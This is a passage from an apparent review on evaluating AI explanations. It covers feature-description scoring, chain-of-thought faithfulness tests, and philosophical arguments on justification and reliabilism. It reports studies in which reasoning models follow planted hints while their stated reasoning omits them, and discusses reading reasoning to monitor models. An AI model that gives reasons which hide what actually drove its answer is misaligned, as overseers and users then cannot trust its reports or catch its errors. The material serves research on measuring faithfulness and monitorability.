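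The choice of explanations further weakens the test. Porbeck and colleagues' figures for how often people agreed imply that at least half of the participants passed each of the 24 explanations on the first three criteria. The test therefore contained no explanation that most people rejected on those criteria, so it couldn't show whether the judges would catch one.

Their repair experiment is more encouraging. Language models scored explanations, then used them to try to fix bugs. In one set of trials with DeepSeek-V3.2, the fix passed its test 34% of the time with the lowest-scoring quarter of explanations, 89% with the highest-scoring quarter, and 50% with no explanation. The scores evidently gave some indication of which repairs would work, but the comparison mixed easy and hard bugs, and an easy bug may lead to both a good explanation and a successful repair.

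### Scoring descriptions of internal features

Researchers rely even more on language models when they study a network's internal features. A sparse autoencoder can produce tens of thousands of features, far too many for people to label. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) describe the usual procedure in *SAEBench*. A language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description, for example "days of the week". It then uses the description to predict which new passages will activate the feature. The score is the accuracy of these predictions.

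The test has three common versions, which differ in what the model has to predict. All three work on tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model divides text into.

| Test | What the model predicts from the description | How researchers score it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How active the feature is at every token of a passage | Correlation with the real activations |
| Detection | Whether a passage contains a token that activates the feature | Classification accuracy |
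| Fuzzing | Whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the description | Classification accuracy |

These scores have an advantage over ratings because they are checked against the network's real activations. They measure the simulatability of a single feature. Researchers use them to compare explanation methods and sparse autoencoders. Karvonen and colleagues scored more than 200 autoencoders on this test and seven others. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) used a similar score to evaluate descriptions of the text that a language model sends to each of its specialised parts. Its method scored 0.49, compared with 0.30 for descriptions based on word statistics.

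### Random networks can score well too

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the procedure to networks that had learned nothing, much as Adebayo and colleagues had done with heat maps. They used Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In some versions they replaced a trained model's parameters with random numbers of similar size, and in another they used the model from before training. They then trained sparse autoencoders on each version and scored 100 features from each autoencoder.

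Trained and random networks had about the same fuzzing scores in the largest model, but the random networks scored noticeably lower in the smallest models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave every token a new random code each time it appeared, so that no feature could respond consistently to a particular word. The scores then fell to about chance, so the test does detect the complete absence of a pattern.

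A random network can score well because it still processes the same word similarly each time. One of its features may respond mainly to the word "Tuesday", and "the word Tuesday" is then an accurate description of that feature. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across different tokens. In trained networks the spread increased in later layers, as expected if those layers combine words into more abstract ideas. In random networks the features stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

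The scores for random networks may therefore be correct. But a high average score is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found anything the network learned, since an autoencoder trained on a random network may score just as well. Heap and colleagues want researchers to routinely report results for random networks and to measure how abstract the features are.

### Scoring a description without reading it

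The test passages can give away the answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, preprint, December 1, 2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. A typical test has 20 passages that activate the feature and five that don't. In an activating passage, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that passage. In each of the other passages, it marks a fixed number of tokens, equal to the average number of active tokens in the activating passages, rounded up.

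Suppose a feature activates on only five tokens of a passage, with values of 10, 4, 2, 1 and 1. Only the first two reach 30% of the maximum, so the passage gets two marks. But it has five active tokens, and if the other activating passages are similar, every non-activating passage will get five marks. Anyone who notices the difference in marks can answer correctly without knowing what the feature is supposed to detect.

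Chen tested a rule that does this. The rule is given the number of marks in the non-activating passages and accepts any passage with a different number. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them with the software's procedure. The test covered 1,001 stored runs for 500 features of GPT-2 small, an early language model. Chen reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of activating passages accepted and the share of non-activating passages rejected. Guessing gives 0.5. The rule scored 0.969, and the language models that were given the descriptions scored 0.838.

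Other sets of test passages contained different clues. In Neuronpedia's short passages, the highest activation was usually on the middle token. In a set that OpenAI released, the five passages with the highest activations came first in the file. The first two rows of the table give balanced accuracy and the last two give correlations, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Test | Rule that ignores the description | Rule's score | Language model's score |
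|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, GPT-2 small | Accept if the number of marks differs from a number given in advance | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Fuzzing, 500 other GPT-2 small features | Accept if a passage has fewer marks than the most heavily marked one | 0.902 | 0.844 |
| Simulation, Neuronpedia passages | Predict activity only on the middle token | 0.720 | 0.386 |
| Simulation, OpenAI passages | Predict activity throughout the first five passages | 0.227 | 0.160 |

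Chen's main rule is given a number that the language models didn't have, which could give it an unfair advantage. The second row shows results for a version that works out the answer from the marks alone. Chen finalized both this version and the analysis before testing it on new features. On a newer model, Gemma 2, there were only 27 stored runs, too few to tell whether this version beats the language models.

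The language models may not have used these clues. GPT-4 never saw the order of the passages in OpenAI's file. On Neuronpedia, neither of the two language models that Chen studied, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B, seemed to count marks, though Gemini was 24 percentage points less likely to accept an activating passage if its middle token was unmarked. When Chen changed the marks so that both kinds of passage followed the same pattern, the counting rule's score fell to 0.499, while Llama's score changed by only 0.001 from 0.861.

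### A two-part criterion

Chen proposes that a score should count as evidence about a description only if

score with the real description > S, and score with a shuffled description ≤ S.

Here S is the best score achieved by any rule on a list fixed in advance. These rules ignore the description and use only how the test was built. A shuffled description is one that belongs to a different feature. The first condition rules out scores that anyone could get without a description, and the second rules out language models that would have done equally well with the wrong description.

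The criterion applies to a language model and a test in combination. Llama 3.1 70B fails it on the original passages, where it scores 0.861 and the counting rule scores 0.969. With the corrected marks, it easily meets the first condition, though its answers were no better than before. Judges that give ratings can also be compared with a simple rule. The judges in the study by Porbeck and colleagues did no better than a rule that ignores the explanation and always answers "pass".

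To see whether any language model could meet both conditions, Chen rebuilt the simulation test for 49 features. The new passages were longer and came from ordinary web pages, and the highest activation could fall anywhere in them. Chen gave the test to Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Jev's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it had the real descriptions, and 0.013 when it had shuffled ones. The best rule based on position reached 0.015, so Jev met both conditions. An open model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.194 with real descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

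These results show that a language model can use what a description says. They also show that the descriptions leave out a lot, because a correlation of 0.331 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in a feature's activity. Some of the shortfall may come from Jev rather than the descriptions.

Chen did not show that published rankings of features or autoencoders are wrong. A clue that raises every score equally leaves the ranking unchanged. Jev ranked the 49 features similarly on the old and new passages, with a rank correlation of 0.732, and a test Chen planned in advance found no sign that the clue about position had changed the order. But that test may not be sensitive enough, because when Chen deliberately added such a clue to half of the features, it detected no harm in any of 200 attempts. Chen also rescored two autoencoders whose published scores differed by 0.03, and correcting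 the marks changed the difference by only 0.004.

There are other reasons to be careful with the rankings. Chen cites another study from 2026 in which the scoring settings affected the scores more than the autoencoder's design did, and fuzzing was the least stable test. A description can also predict very well which text activates a feature but be wrong about what the feature does inside the network, so a high score doesn't show that the description would help anyone predict the model's behaviour.

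## When a language model gives its own reasons, do they show why it acted?

The feature descriptions on Neuronpedia come from one model describing another. Most users instead see the reasons a model gives for its own answers, and many researchers also rely on them. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought treated it as a way to make a model interpretable. The share was higher for medical AI (16 of 42 papers) and autonomous systems (17 of 27), where mistakes are dangerous.

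A language model produces its reasoning and its answer by the same process, predicting one token after another from the text so far. The reasoning can affect the answer because it becomes part of that text. But the question and the knowledge stored in the model's weights can also affect the answer without passing through the written reasoning. A post-hoc explanation, written after the answer, can't have affected it.

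Training doesn't ensure accurate reasons either. Models first learn to continue text that people wrote, which teaches them what good reasons look like. Many then go through reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers, regardless of the reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) cites an experiment in which this kind of training lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points while accuracy stayed the same.

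### The hint experiment

Researchers can't list all of a model's real reasons, but they can add one and see whether the model reports it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). It has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours B.
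3. Keep only the cases where the answer changed to the hinted one.
4. Check whether the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

Turpin and colleagues found that hints often changed models' answers but that the models' reasoning rarely mentioned them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested models trained to reason at length. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that when a hint had changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

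Young repeated the experiment on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In the main analysis, another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the reasoning for 10,276 changed answers and found that it acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not clearly acknowledge hints more often. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its figure in the earlier experiment. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a different judging standard and changes to the model may explain the difference.

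These rates determine how much a reader learns when the reasoning doesn't mention a hint. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a hint changed the answer, and that reasoning never mentions a hint that had no effect. If models leave out 30% of the hints that did have an effect, as in Young's data, a missing mention lowers the chance that the hint changed the answer to 23%. If they leave out 75%, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, the chance falls only to 43%. Outside an experiment, the reader usually doesn't know which hint to look for.

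Step 3 can also go wrong. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model may change its answer and explanation when asked the same question twice, so a single run is weak evidence about faithfulness. Some answers will move to the hinted option by chance, which matters most when the hint is weak. With Young's visual hint, which put the target answer first in the list, the answer changed in only 186 of 5,976 runs, and random variation could account for many of those changes.

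In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer that a user sees. In 55.4% of the 10,506 cases where a model's answer followed a hint, hint-related words appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer. They appeared in both in 32.4% of cases, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. Someone who reads only the final answer will therefore miss much of what the reasoning contains.

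The exact figures are less certain because Young searched for keywords, including ordinary words such as "consistent", "source", "pattern" and "evaluation". Reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens may contain these by chance. A short final answer also leaves out most of the reasoning, so leaving out a hint doesn't show that the model was hiding it.

### Mentioning a hint and depending on it

How often reasoning is found to acknowledge a hint depends heavily on the method used to judge it. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases. The first searched for set phrases, such as a reference to the professor, and classified 74.4% of the cases as faithful. The second accepted all of those cases and sent the rest to a panel of three language models, which raised the figure to 82.6%. The third, the Claude Sonnet 4 judge,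 assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint or only mentioned it, and classified 69.7% as faithful.

The table compares the second and third classifiers and gives Cohen's kappa for their agreement.

| Hint | Changed answers | Faithful, phrases and panel | Faithful, Sonnet judge | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
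| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| The answer that an automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |

If a model's reasoning mentions the professor's view, works through the problem and reaches the professor's answer for apparently independent reasons, a phrase search counts it as faithful because it mentions the professor. A judge looking for signs that the answer depended on the professor's view may count it as unfaithful, because the text presents that view as a side remark although it changed the answer. With the professor hint, the phrase search and panel counted 883 cases as faithful that the Sonnet judge counted as unfaithful, and the reverse happened only twice.

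The choice of classifier also changes which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models with the phrases and panel, at 98.9%, and seventh with the Sonnet judge, at 68.3%. If a developer reports only one figure, it may reflect the classifier as much as the model. Young doesn't claim any of the classifiers is correct, and recommends reporting the range of results from several.

### Changing the reasoning

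A second group of tests checks whether the written reasoning affects the answer. Researchers change the reasoning and then have the model answer from the changed version. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced several of these tests.

| Change | Result that counts as faithful | Why faithful reasoning might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning off early | The answer changes | The model can finish the problem without writing the rest |
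| Insert a mistake in one step and let the model continue | The answer changes | The model notices the mistake and corrects it |
| Replace the reasoning with dots | The answer changes | The model can also reach the answer without writing |
| Reword the reasoning but keep its meaning | The answer stays the same | The model's answers vary from run to run |

Suppose a model has to work out how many usable pens are in three boxes of 12 if five pens are broken. It writes "3 × 12 = 36" and then "36 − 5 = 31". If researchers change 36 to 38 and the model answers 33, it has used the written number. If it still answers 31, it may have ignored the text, or it may have detected the error.

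Basu and Chakraborty deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models and counted a sentence as necessary if deleting it changed the answer. On school mathematics problems, 92.5% of sentences were necessary for the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, compared with 8.8% for GPT-5.4 and 4.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi-K2.5's accuracy was 96% with reasoning and 2% without, but only 1.4% of its sentences were necessary, so it needed to write some reasoning but rarely needed any particular sentence.

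Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning "decorative" when it doesn't improve accuracy and its steps are rarely necessary. But a low necessity score alone is weak evidence that a model didn't use its reasoning, because good reasoning often repeats itself and a capable model can fill in one missing step. Also, when a developer hides the full reasoning, the method can test only the steps in the text that the model returns.

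A high score can be misleading too. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest score for classifying film reviews as positive or negative, with 88.3% of steps necessary and 1.6% sufficient. With only two possible answers, guessing at random when given a single step would have matched the original answer about half the time. The 1.6% figure would make more sense if o4-mini often returned no usable answer and the test counted this as a changed answer.

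### Removing a step from the model's weights

A fact deleted from the text remains in the model's weights, so Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) changed the weights in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*. They trained a model to be less likely to produce one step of its reasoning, a procedure called unlearning. They then asked for the answer again, with no written reasoning. If unlearning any of the steps changed the answer, they counted the reasoning as faithful.

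Unlearning could also change answers by damaging the model more generally. Tutek and colleagues checked for this with 20 other questions from the same dataset, and at least 94% of those answers stayed the same on average. Scores on a broad test of knowledge hardly changed.

Across four small models and four datasets, unlearning a step changed the answer in 22% to 71% of cases. It usually found more faithful reasoning than inserting a mistake did. For one Llama model on science questions, the figures were 40% for unlearning and 16% for inserted mistakes. With Phi-3 on another dataset the order was reversed, at 22% and 50%. (The steps that mattered most under unlearning were not, in general, the ones people thought gave the answer most support. The correlation was only 0.15.)

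Tutek and colleagues regard their figure as a lower bound, because unlearning may fail to remove the knowledge or the model may have another way to reach the same answer. But a changed answer shows only that the model's answer depended on knowledge in the written step, and the model might have used that knowledge without following the step. The test also covers only questions that the model answers the same way with and without written reasoning, so it leaves out the cases where written reasoning makes the most difference.

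### Do the tests agree?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, applied other tests to reasoning that had failed the hint test. In their main experiments with three small models, at least 80% of the reasoning failed because it didn't mention the hint. Much of this reasoning passed when they tested it by replacing it with dots or by making the model unlearn its steps. For one Llama model, at least half of the cases that could be tested by unlearning counted as faithful.

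These results are compatible, because the hint test checks whether the text reports one particular cause, while the others check whether the text, or the knowledge in it, affects the answer. Reasoning can affect the answer a great deal and still leave out the hint. Long reasoning also passes the unlearning test more easily, since only one step has to matter.

In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether training for one kind of faithfulness improves the others. They sampled several pieces of reasoning for each question, scored them on one metric, and trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring one. Then they measured the trained model on the other metrics.

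Among the four tests that change the text, training a model on one improved its results on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on a second. If training on one test had no effect on the others, about 36 would improve by chance. But training a model to respond to inserted mistakes made it worse on the rewording test in 8 of 12 comparisons. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because the mistake test rewards a model for changing its answer when the text changes, while the rewording test rewards it for keeping the same answer.

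Training on the unlearning metric carried over more reliably, improving scores on the text-based metrics in 47 of 55 comparisons. This makes it the better target of those Sun and colleagues tried, at least for small models and multiple-choice questions. But agreement among the metrics doesn't show that any of them is right, and Sun and colleagues say they don't claim to verify them. A developer who trains a model on one test and reports a better score on the same test has given little evidence that the model's reasoning is more faithful in general.

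### Reasoning that leaves something out

Zaman and Srivastava argue that the hint test does not distinguish unfaithful reasoning from incomplete reasoning, and that any readable explanation must be incomplete. They asked each question many times and estimated the chance that at least one of several samples would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the chance for one model was close to 90% with 16 samples.

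That figure is less reassuring for a user who sees only one sample. If each sample independently has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 samples is 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89, but the chance that a single sample doesn't mention it is 87%. More samples also made little difference for the small models when the hint was in the metadata or in marks beside the answers.

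Their second argument is stronger. They measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the reasoning, even when the reasoning doesn't mention it. Let p(question, reasoning) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer. Then

direct effect = p(question with hint, original reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(original question, reasoning written with the hint) − p(original question, original reasoning).

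Suppose the hinted answer starts with a probability of 0.10. Adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning raises the probability to 0.25, a direct effect of 0.15. Leaving out the hint but using the reasoning the model wrote when it saw the hint raises the probability to 0.40, an indirect effect of 0.30. In the real experiments with the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three datasets.

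The reasoning therefore helped determine the answer, rather than just justifying one the model had already chosen. But a reader would see an argument for the professor's answer without learning that the professor's opinion had prompted it. Similarly, if an applicant's postcode led a lender's model to write a persuasive argument about income, that argument could affect the decision without revealing the postcode's role.

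METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, defends written reasoning on different grounds in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It treats the reasoning as a scratchpad. A model can take in a simple hint without writing anything down, but it needs the scratchpad for a harder task, so some of its reasoning has to appear in the text.

METR tested this with mathematics problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts. It added clues to the answers, some trivial and others puzzles that the model had to solve. METR counted a clue as needing written reasoning if the model, without writing any reasoning, gave the clue's solution a probability of 1% or less. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which the reasoning plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue.

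This standard is looser than the one in the hint experiments. For example, METR describes a clue that the answer is 7 + 8 × 2. Reasoning that attributes the numbers to a dream, then does the multiplication and addition, passes because the steps are visible. When METR required the reasoning to mention the clue, models were not reliably faithful even with complex clues. The three cases also come from runs that a language-model judge had flagged and researchers had reviewed, so the count would miss any unfaithful run that the judge did not flag.

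METR then gave a language model only the problem, the reasoning and the answer, and asked whether the first model had used a clue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used one and 96.2% of those that didn't. It was therefore about 26 times as likely to flag a run that used a clue as one that didn't (0.993 / 0.038), which makes a flag far stronger evidence than most ratings of explanations. Many flags would still be false alarms if the behaviour were rare. If one run in 1,000 used a clue, only about 2.5% of the flagged runs would have used one.

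The experiment favoured detection in some ways. METR used an unusual prompt to make models follow the clues, which may have led them to mention the clues more often. The detector could also see the problems, and those in the runs with clues were harder for the models than those in the runs without. The result still supports reading a model's reasoning to look for behaviour that takes several steps of planning or calculation. It gives much less support for relying on the reasoning to reveal a simple influence that needs no written steps, such as a preference for applicants from certain postcodes.

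In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) also see value in reading a model's reasoning, which they call a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. As Young reports, they warn that rewarding only the final result during training can make the reasoning less readable and less faithful. A good result for one model may therefore not hold for its successor.

### Training models to describe themselves

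If ordinary training doesn't reward accurate self-description, developers could reward it directly, but correct descriptions to train on are hard to find. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that the right explanation depends on what the particular model does, and training changes the model. Researchers therefore can't reuse one set of correct explanations for every model, or even throughout the training of one.

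Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, built their training examples from experiments on a fixed model. In one task, they removed a hint from a question and recorded whether the model's answer changed, then trained a copy of the model to predict the result. In other tasks, the copy learned to predict the effect of changing an internal activation, or to describe which text activates a feature.

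On the feature task, a copy of Llama 3.1 8B learned to describe the original model better than other models did. A language-model judge gave its descriptions an average of 76.2 out of 100 for similarity to the existing labels, compared with 70.3 for a different model of the same size and 74.1 for a Llama model almost nine times as large. The gap was wider when they described whole activations, a task none of them had trained on. The copy scored 49.7 for how well its descriptions predicted the original model's activity, compared with 21.1 for the different model of the same size and 33.8 for the larger Llama.

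Li, Guo and colleagues interpret this as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own workings. But an earlier Llama model of the same size scored about as well as the copy, with 77.0 on features and 49.3 on activations. The advantage may therefore come from similar internal representations rather than from self-explanation itself. The existing labels also came from an automated procedure, so a close match shows only that a model has learned to reproduce that procedure's descriptions.

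*Self-CTRL* (2026) trains models to be consistent instead. A model first describes how it handles a type of request, such as one that involves discrimination, and then separately responds to a request of that type. Training rewards the model when its description predicts its response, which is a test of simulatability.

A model can become more consistent by describing its behaviour more accurately or by changing its behaviour to fit the description. In *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) regard both as useful goals, but only the first makes the model better at explaining what it already does. A model can also predict its behaviour correctly but give the wrong reason. For example, it may predict that it will refuse a request and attribute the refusal to the harm involved, when a single word triggered it.

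## Does a good explanation show that a decision is justified?

Even if a language model reports its true reason for refusing a request, the reason may be a bad one. Philosophers distinguish a motivating reason, which moved someone to act, from a normative reason, which counts in favour of the act. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives the example of John, who thinks he may have caught a blood-borne disease. He donates blood because the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result, and he can't be bothered to see his doctor. His motive fully explains the donation but doesn't justify it, because he could have got the same information from a doctor's test without putting other patients at risk.

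*Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, a 2025 paper, argues against explaining a model's output in terms of reasons, because a reason explanation assumes a decision-maker with recognisable concerns and beliefs. It recommends treating explanations of models as accounts of causes. What caused an output is still a separate question from what would justify it, and faithfulness concerns only the cause.

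### A bad reason revealed and a good reason borrowed

Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, describe a dermatologist who disagrees with an AI about whether a skin lesion is cancer. The dermatologist hesitates because the AI is more accurate on average than doctors with similar experience. A heat map then shows that the pixels contributing most to the AI's answer are far from the lesion. Those pixels are probably irrelevant to the diagnosis, so the dermatologist rejects the AI's answer.

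If the heat map is faithful, it revealed a bad reason for the AI's answer. But the map only showed which pixels influenced the answer, and the dermatologist needed medical knowledge to see that they were medically irrelevant. The answer could still be correct by luck.

Conversely, someone can offer a good reason for a decision made on other grounds. Suppose a lender's only good ground for refusing a loan is that repayments would take more than 40% of the applicant's income. The lender's model ignores repayments and refuses everyone from postcode X. A separate program writes the refusal letters and searches each applicant's file for a respectable reason.

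| Applicant | Postcode | Repayments as share of income | Right decision | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | X | 45% | Refuse | Refuse |
| Ben | X | 20% | Approve | Refuse |
| Carla | Y | 45% | Refuse | Approve |
| David | Y | 20% | Approve | Approve |

According to Ana's letter, repayments would take 45% of her income. This is true and a good reason to refuse her, and a sound lender would also have done so. But the model would have refused her at 20% as well, as it refused Ben, and it approved Carla with the same finances. The letter shows that someone could justify this one refusal, but it is no evidence that the lender makes its decisions on good grounds.

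### Justification instead of explanation

Babic and colleagues argue that people affected by a decision need normative reasons for it, and that looking for motivating reasons inside a complex model is mostly futile. They criticise LIME because the linear model it fits for one applicant may not suit another, just as a straight line can touch a curve at one point but can't follow it everywhere. (This shows that the explanation is local, which doesn't make it wrong about that applicant.)

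Babic and colleagues compare justifying an AI's decision to an appeal in a US federal court. The appeals judge usually examines the reasons the trial judge gave, without trying to discover what really motivated the judge. Similarly, someone defending an AI's decision should give a moral case for how it distributes expected benefits and harms. For a kidney queue, that case might be based on each patient's need, the chance of a successful transplant and the years of life it would add. It might also rule out any use of race, whatever the consequences. Babic and colleagues want people to make this case because facts alone can't settle which moral principle should take priority. They conclude that a model can be trusted without an explanation if it is reliable and justifiable.

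However, some justifications depend on how the system reached its decisions. Nobody can honestly claim that race played no part without knowing something about what the model used. Babic and colleagues describe a queue in which 50 older white patients in poor health come before 50 younger Black patients in good health. They find this order hard to justify, but suggest that someone might defend it if a random process such as coin flips had set it. The chance that a random order would put those particular 50 patients first is about 1 in 10²⁹, so anyone offering this defence would need strong evidence of how the queue was made.

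Another of their examples is a transparent rule for allocating organs that is fair except that it lowers the chances of patients who drive red sports cars. They use it to show that understanding a system isn't enough for trust, since people who understood this rule would trust it less. If the same rule were hidden in a neural network, a reviewer who looked only at the overall distribution of organs might never notice it, because few patients drive red sports cars. A faithful explanation could reveal the rule and so undermine the justification for a decision, even though an explanation can't provide that justification. The comparison with courts allows for this too, because Babic and colleagues accept that an appeals judge would consider evidence that the trial judge had taken a bribe.

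### Is a reliable record enough?

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gives true results. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, describe a version for AI called computational reliabilism. Its argument runs as follows:

1. People are justified in believing the outputs of a process that is right most of the time.
2. They can establish that an AI system is such a process without looking inside it. The evidence can come from its technical performance, its fit with established science, and scrutiny by other researchers.
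3. They can therefore be justified in believing the outputs of a system that nobody can explain.

As an example of scrutiny, Durán and Pozzi describe how an AI system suggested the drug baricitinib for treating COVID-19. Other researchers warned that it might increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team behind the system then advised caution for those patients. This debate improved the recommendation without anyone explaining the model.

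Doctors rely on many treatments that researchers don't fully understand, such as paracetamol, which has been used for decades although how it relieves pain is still partly unknown. The philosopher Alex London drew on such cases in 2019, as Buijsman (2026) describes in *Accuracy is not all you need!*. London argued that where doctors don't know the underlying causes, choosing a more explainable but less accurate system can harm patients through missed diseases and unnecessary tests.

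Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, adds that human experts are opaque too. Irrelevant features may unconsciously influence how scientists classify data, but their colleagues can have rational grounds for trusting the results. This is a good reply to anyone who demands complete transparency from AI, but it doesn't show that partial explanations are useless, and scientists do ask one another for reasons.

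Krishnan made a related case in 2020 against treating interpretability as a goal in itself. As Buijsman summarises it, people want interpretable models for three purposes, each of which can be achieved without interpretability. A model's reliability can justify believing its output. Statistics on outcomes can reveal discrimination, and developers can correct it without explaining the model. To combine their own judgement with the AI's, people need to know only which features it used. Buijsman doubts this third solution because, in experiments, showing people the importance of each feature improved their decisions little or not at all.

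Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, reaches a similar conclusion, that the kinds of trust appropriate for AI don't require explainability. Other kinds plausibly do, but Baron considers them inappropriate for AI. Fan replied in 2025 that people cannot appropriately trust an opaque system. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, sides with Baron, who holds that people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if past experience gives them good grounds to expect it to perform well. A strict form of Fan's condition would also rule out trusting the human experts whom Peters describes.

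### When the data change

A model that is accurate for the wrong reason is a hard case for these views. Suppose doctors at one hospital put a ruler beside the lesion in 90% of their photographs of cancers and 10% of their photographs of harmless lesions. One model classifies the photographs by the lesion's appearance, while another labels a photograph "cancer" whenever it detects a ruler. Both are right 90% of the time. Doctors at a second clinic put rulers in half of their photographs of each kind.

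| Model | Accuracy at the hospital | Accuracy at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Examines the lesion | 90% | 90% |
| Detects the ruler | 90% | 50% |

Both models are equally likely to produce the accuracy figure from the hospital, so the figure doesn't help the clinic tell which one it is getting. A faithful heat map would distinguish them immediately.

A reliabilist can answer that the hospital's record was too narrow and that the developer should have tested the model at several clinics. This is a good answer, and such a test would also measure how far accuracy falls, which a heat map can't do. The developer still has to know which conditions to vary, though. Schuster and Boge accept that extensive testing can partly replace understanding, but say it is unclear how to judge when the tests are numerous and varied enough. Baron's condition raises the same problem, because past success is a sound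 basis only if new cases resemble the old ones in the ways that affect the model's output.

Explanations can suggest what to test. If a heat map highlights the ruler, the developer can remove rulers from the photographs and measure the effect. But a map that highlights the lesion doesn't show that the model has learned a medically sound pattern there.

Testing and observation can also reveal causes without any explanation method. Buijsman describes how Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars on the highway. People could easily guess that the moon's colour and shape caused the mistake, but only after it had happened. Buijsman expects many other mistakes to be harder to diagnose.

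A system that decides on bad grounds can be unacceptable even if it stays accurate. Durán and Pozzi discuss a classifier that reportedly identified criminals from photographs of their faces with 95% accuracy. They call it reliable but say that nobody should trust it, because a judge who sentenced people by nose shape would violate due process. Buijsman thinks that computational reliabilism would not even count such a system as reliable, since expert knowledge does not support treating faces as signs of criminality. Both objections depend on knowing what the classifier uses, which is easy when its only input is a photograph of a face but much harder when a model has hundreds of inputs.

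Reliabilists reply that users also need grounds for trusting an explanation method, since it may be biased or leave out something important. If users rely on a second explanation method to check the first, they need a third to check the second, a problem Durán and Pozzi call a transparency regress. Researchers can sometimes stop the regress by testing a method directly, for example by checking whether its heat maps change when they randomise the model. Such tests are evidence of the method's reliability, so anyone who relies on explanations also needs some of the kind of evidence reliabilists recommend.

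### Does an explanation entitle a doctor to check less?

Under Ferrario and Loi's definition, a physician who fully trusts an AI relies on it with little or no monitoring because of a justified belief that it is trustworthy. They argue that explanations do not help to justify that belief, and so do not justify less monitoring. Explanations therefore do not, in their view, contribute to this kind of trust.

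Tests on known cases, not explanations, measure how often a system is right. Explanations may help a developer find and correct faults, but the reason to trust the corrected model is its performance in new tests. If an opaque model had succeeded in many more, and more varied, tests than an explainable one, a physician would have no good reason to check the explainable model less. A physician who uses an explanation to decide whether to accept an answer is monitoring the AI, so the explanation is useful only while the monitoring continues.

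The ruler example supports this argument. Suppose a dermatologist at the hospital checks the heat maps for the first 50 patients, finds them sensible and stops checking. If the model relies on rulers only in some kinds of photograph, those maps may not have shown this. At the new clinic, only a dermatologist who still checks the maps has a chance of noticing the problem.

Patients are in a different position because they rely on the physician and the AI together. Ferrario and Loi think explanations can support this trust by helping the physician reject bad answers. The public can then trust the AI as physicians use it, because physicians don't trust it completely.

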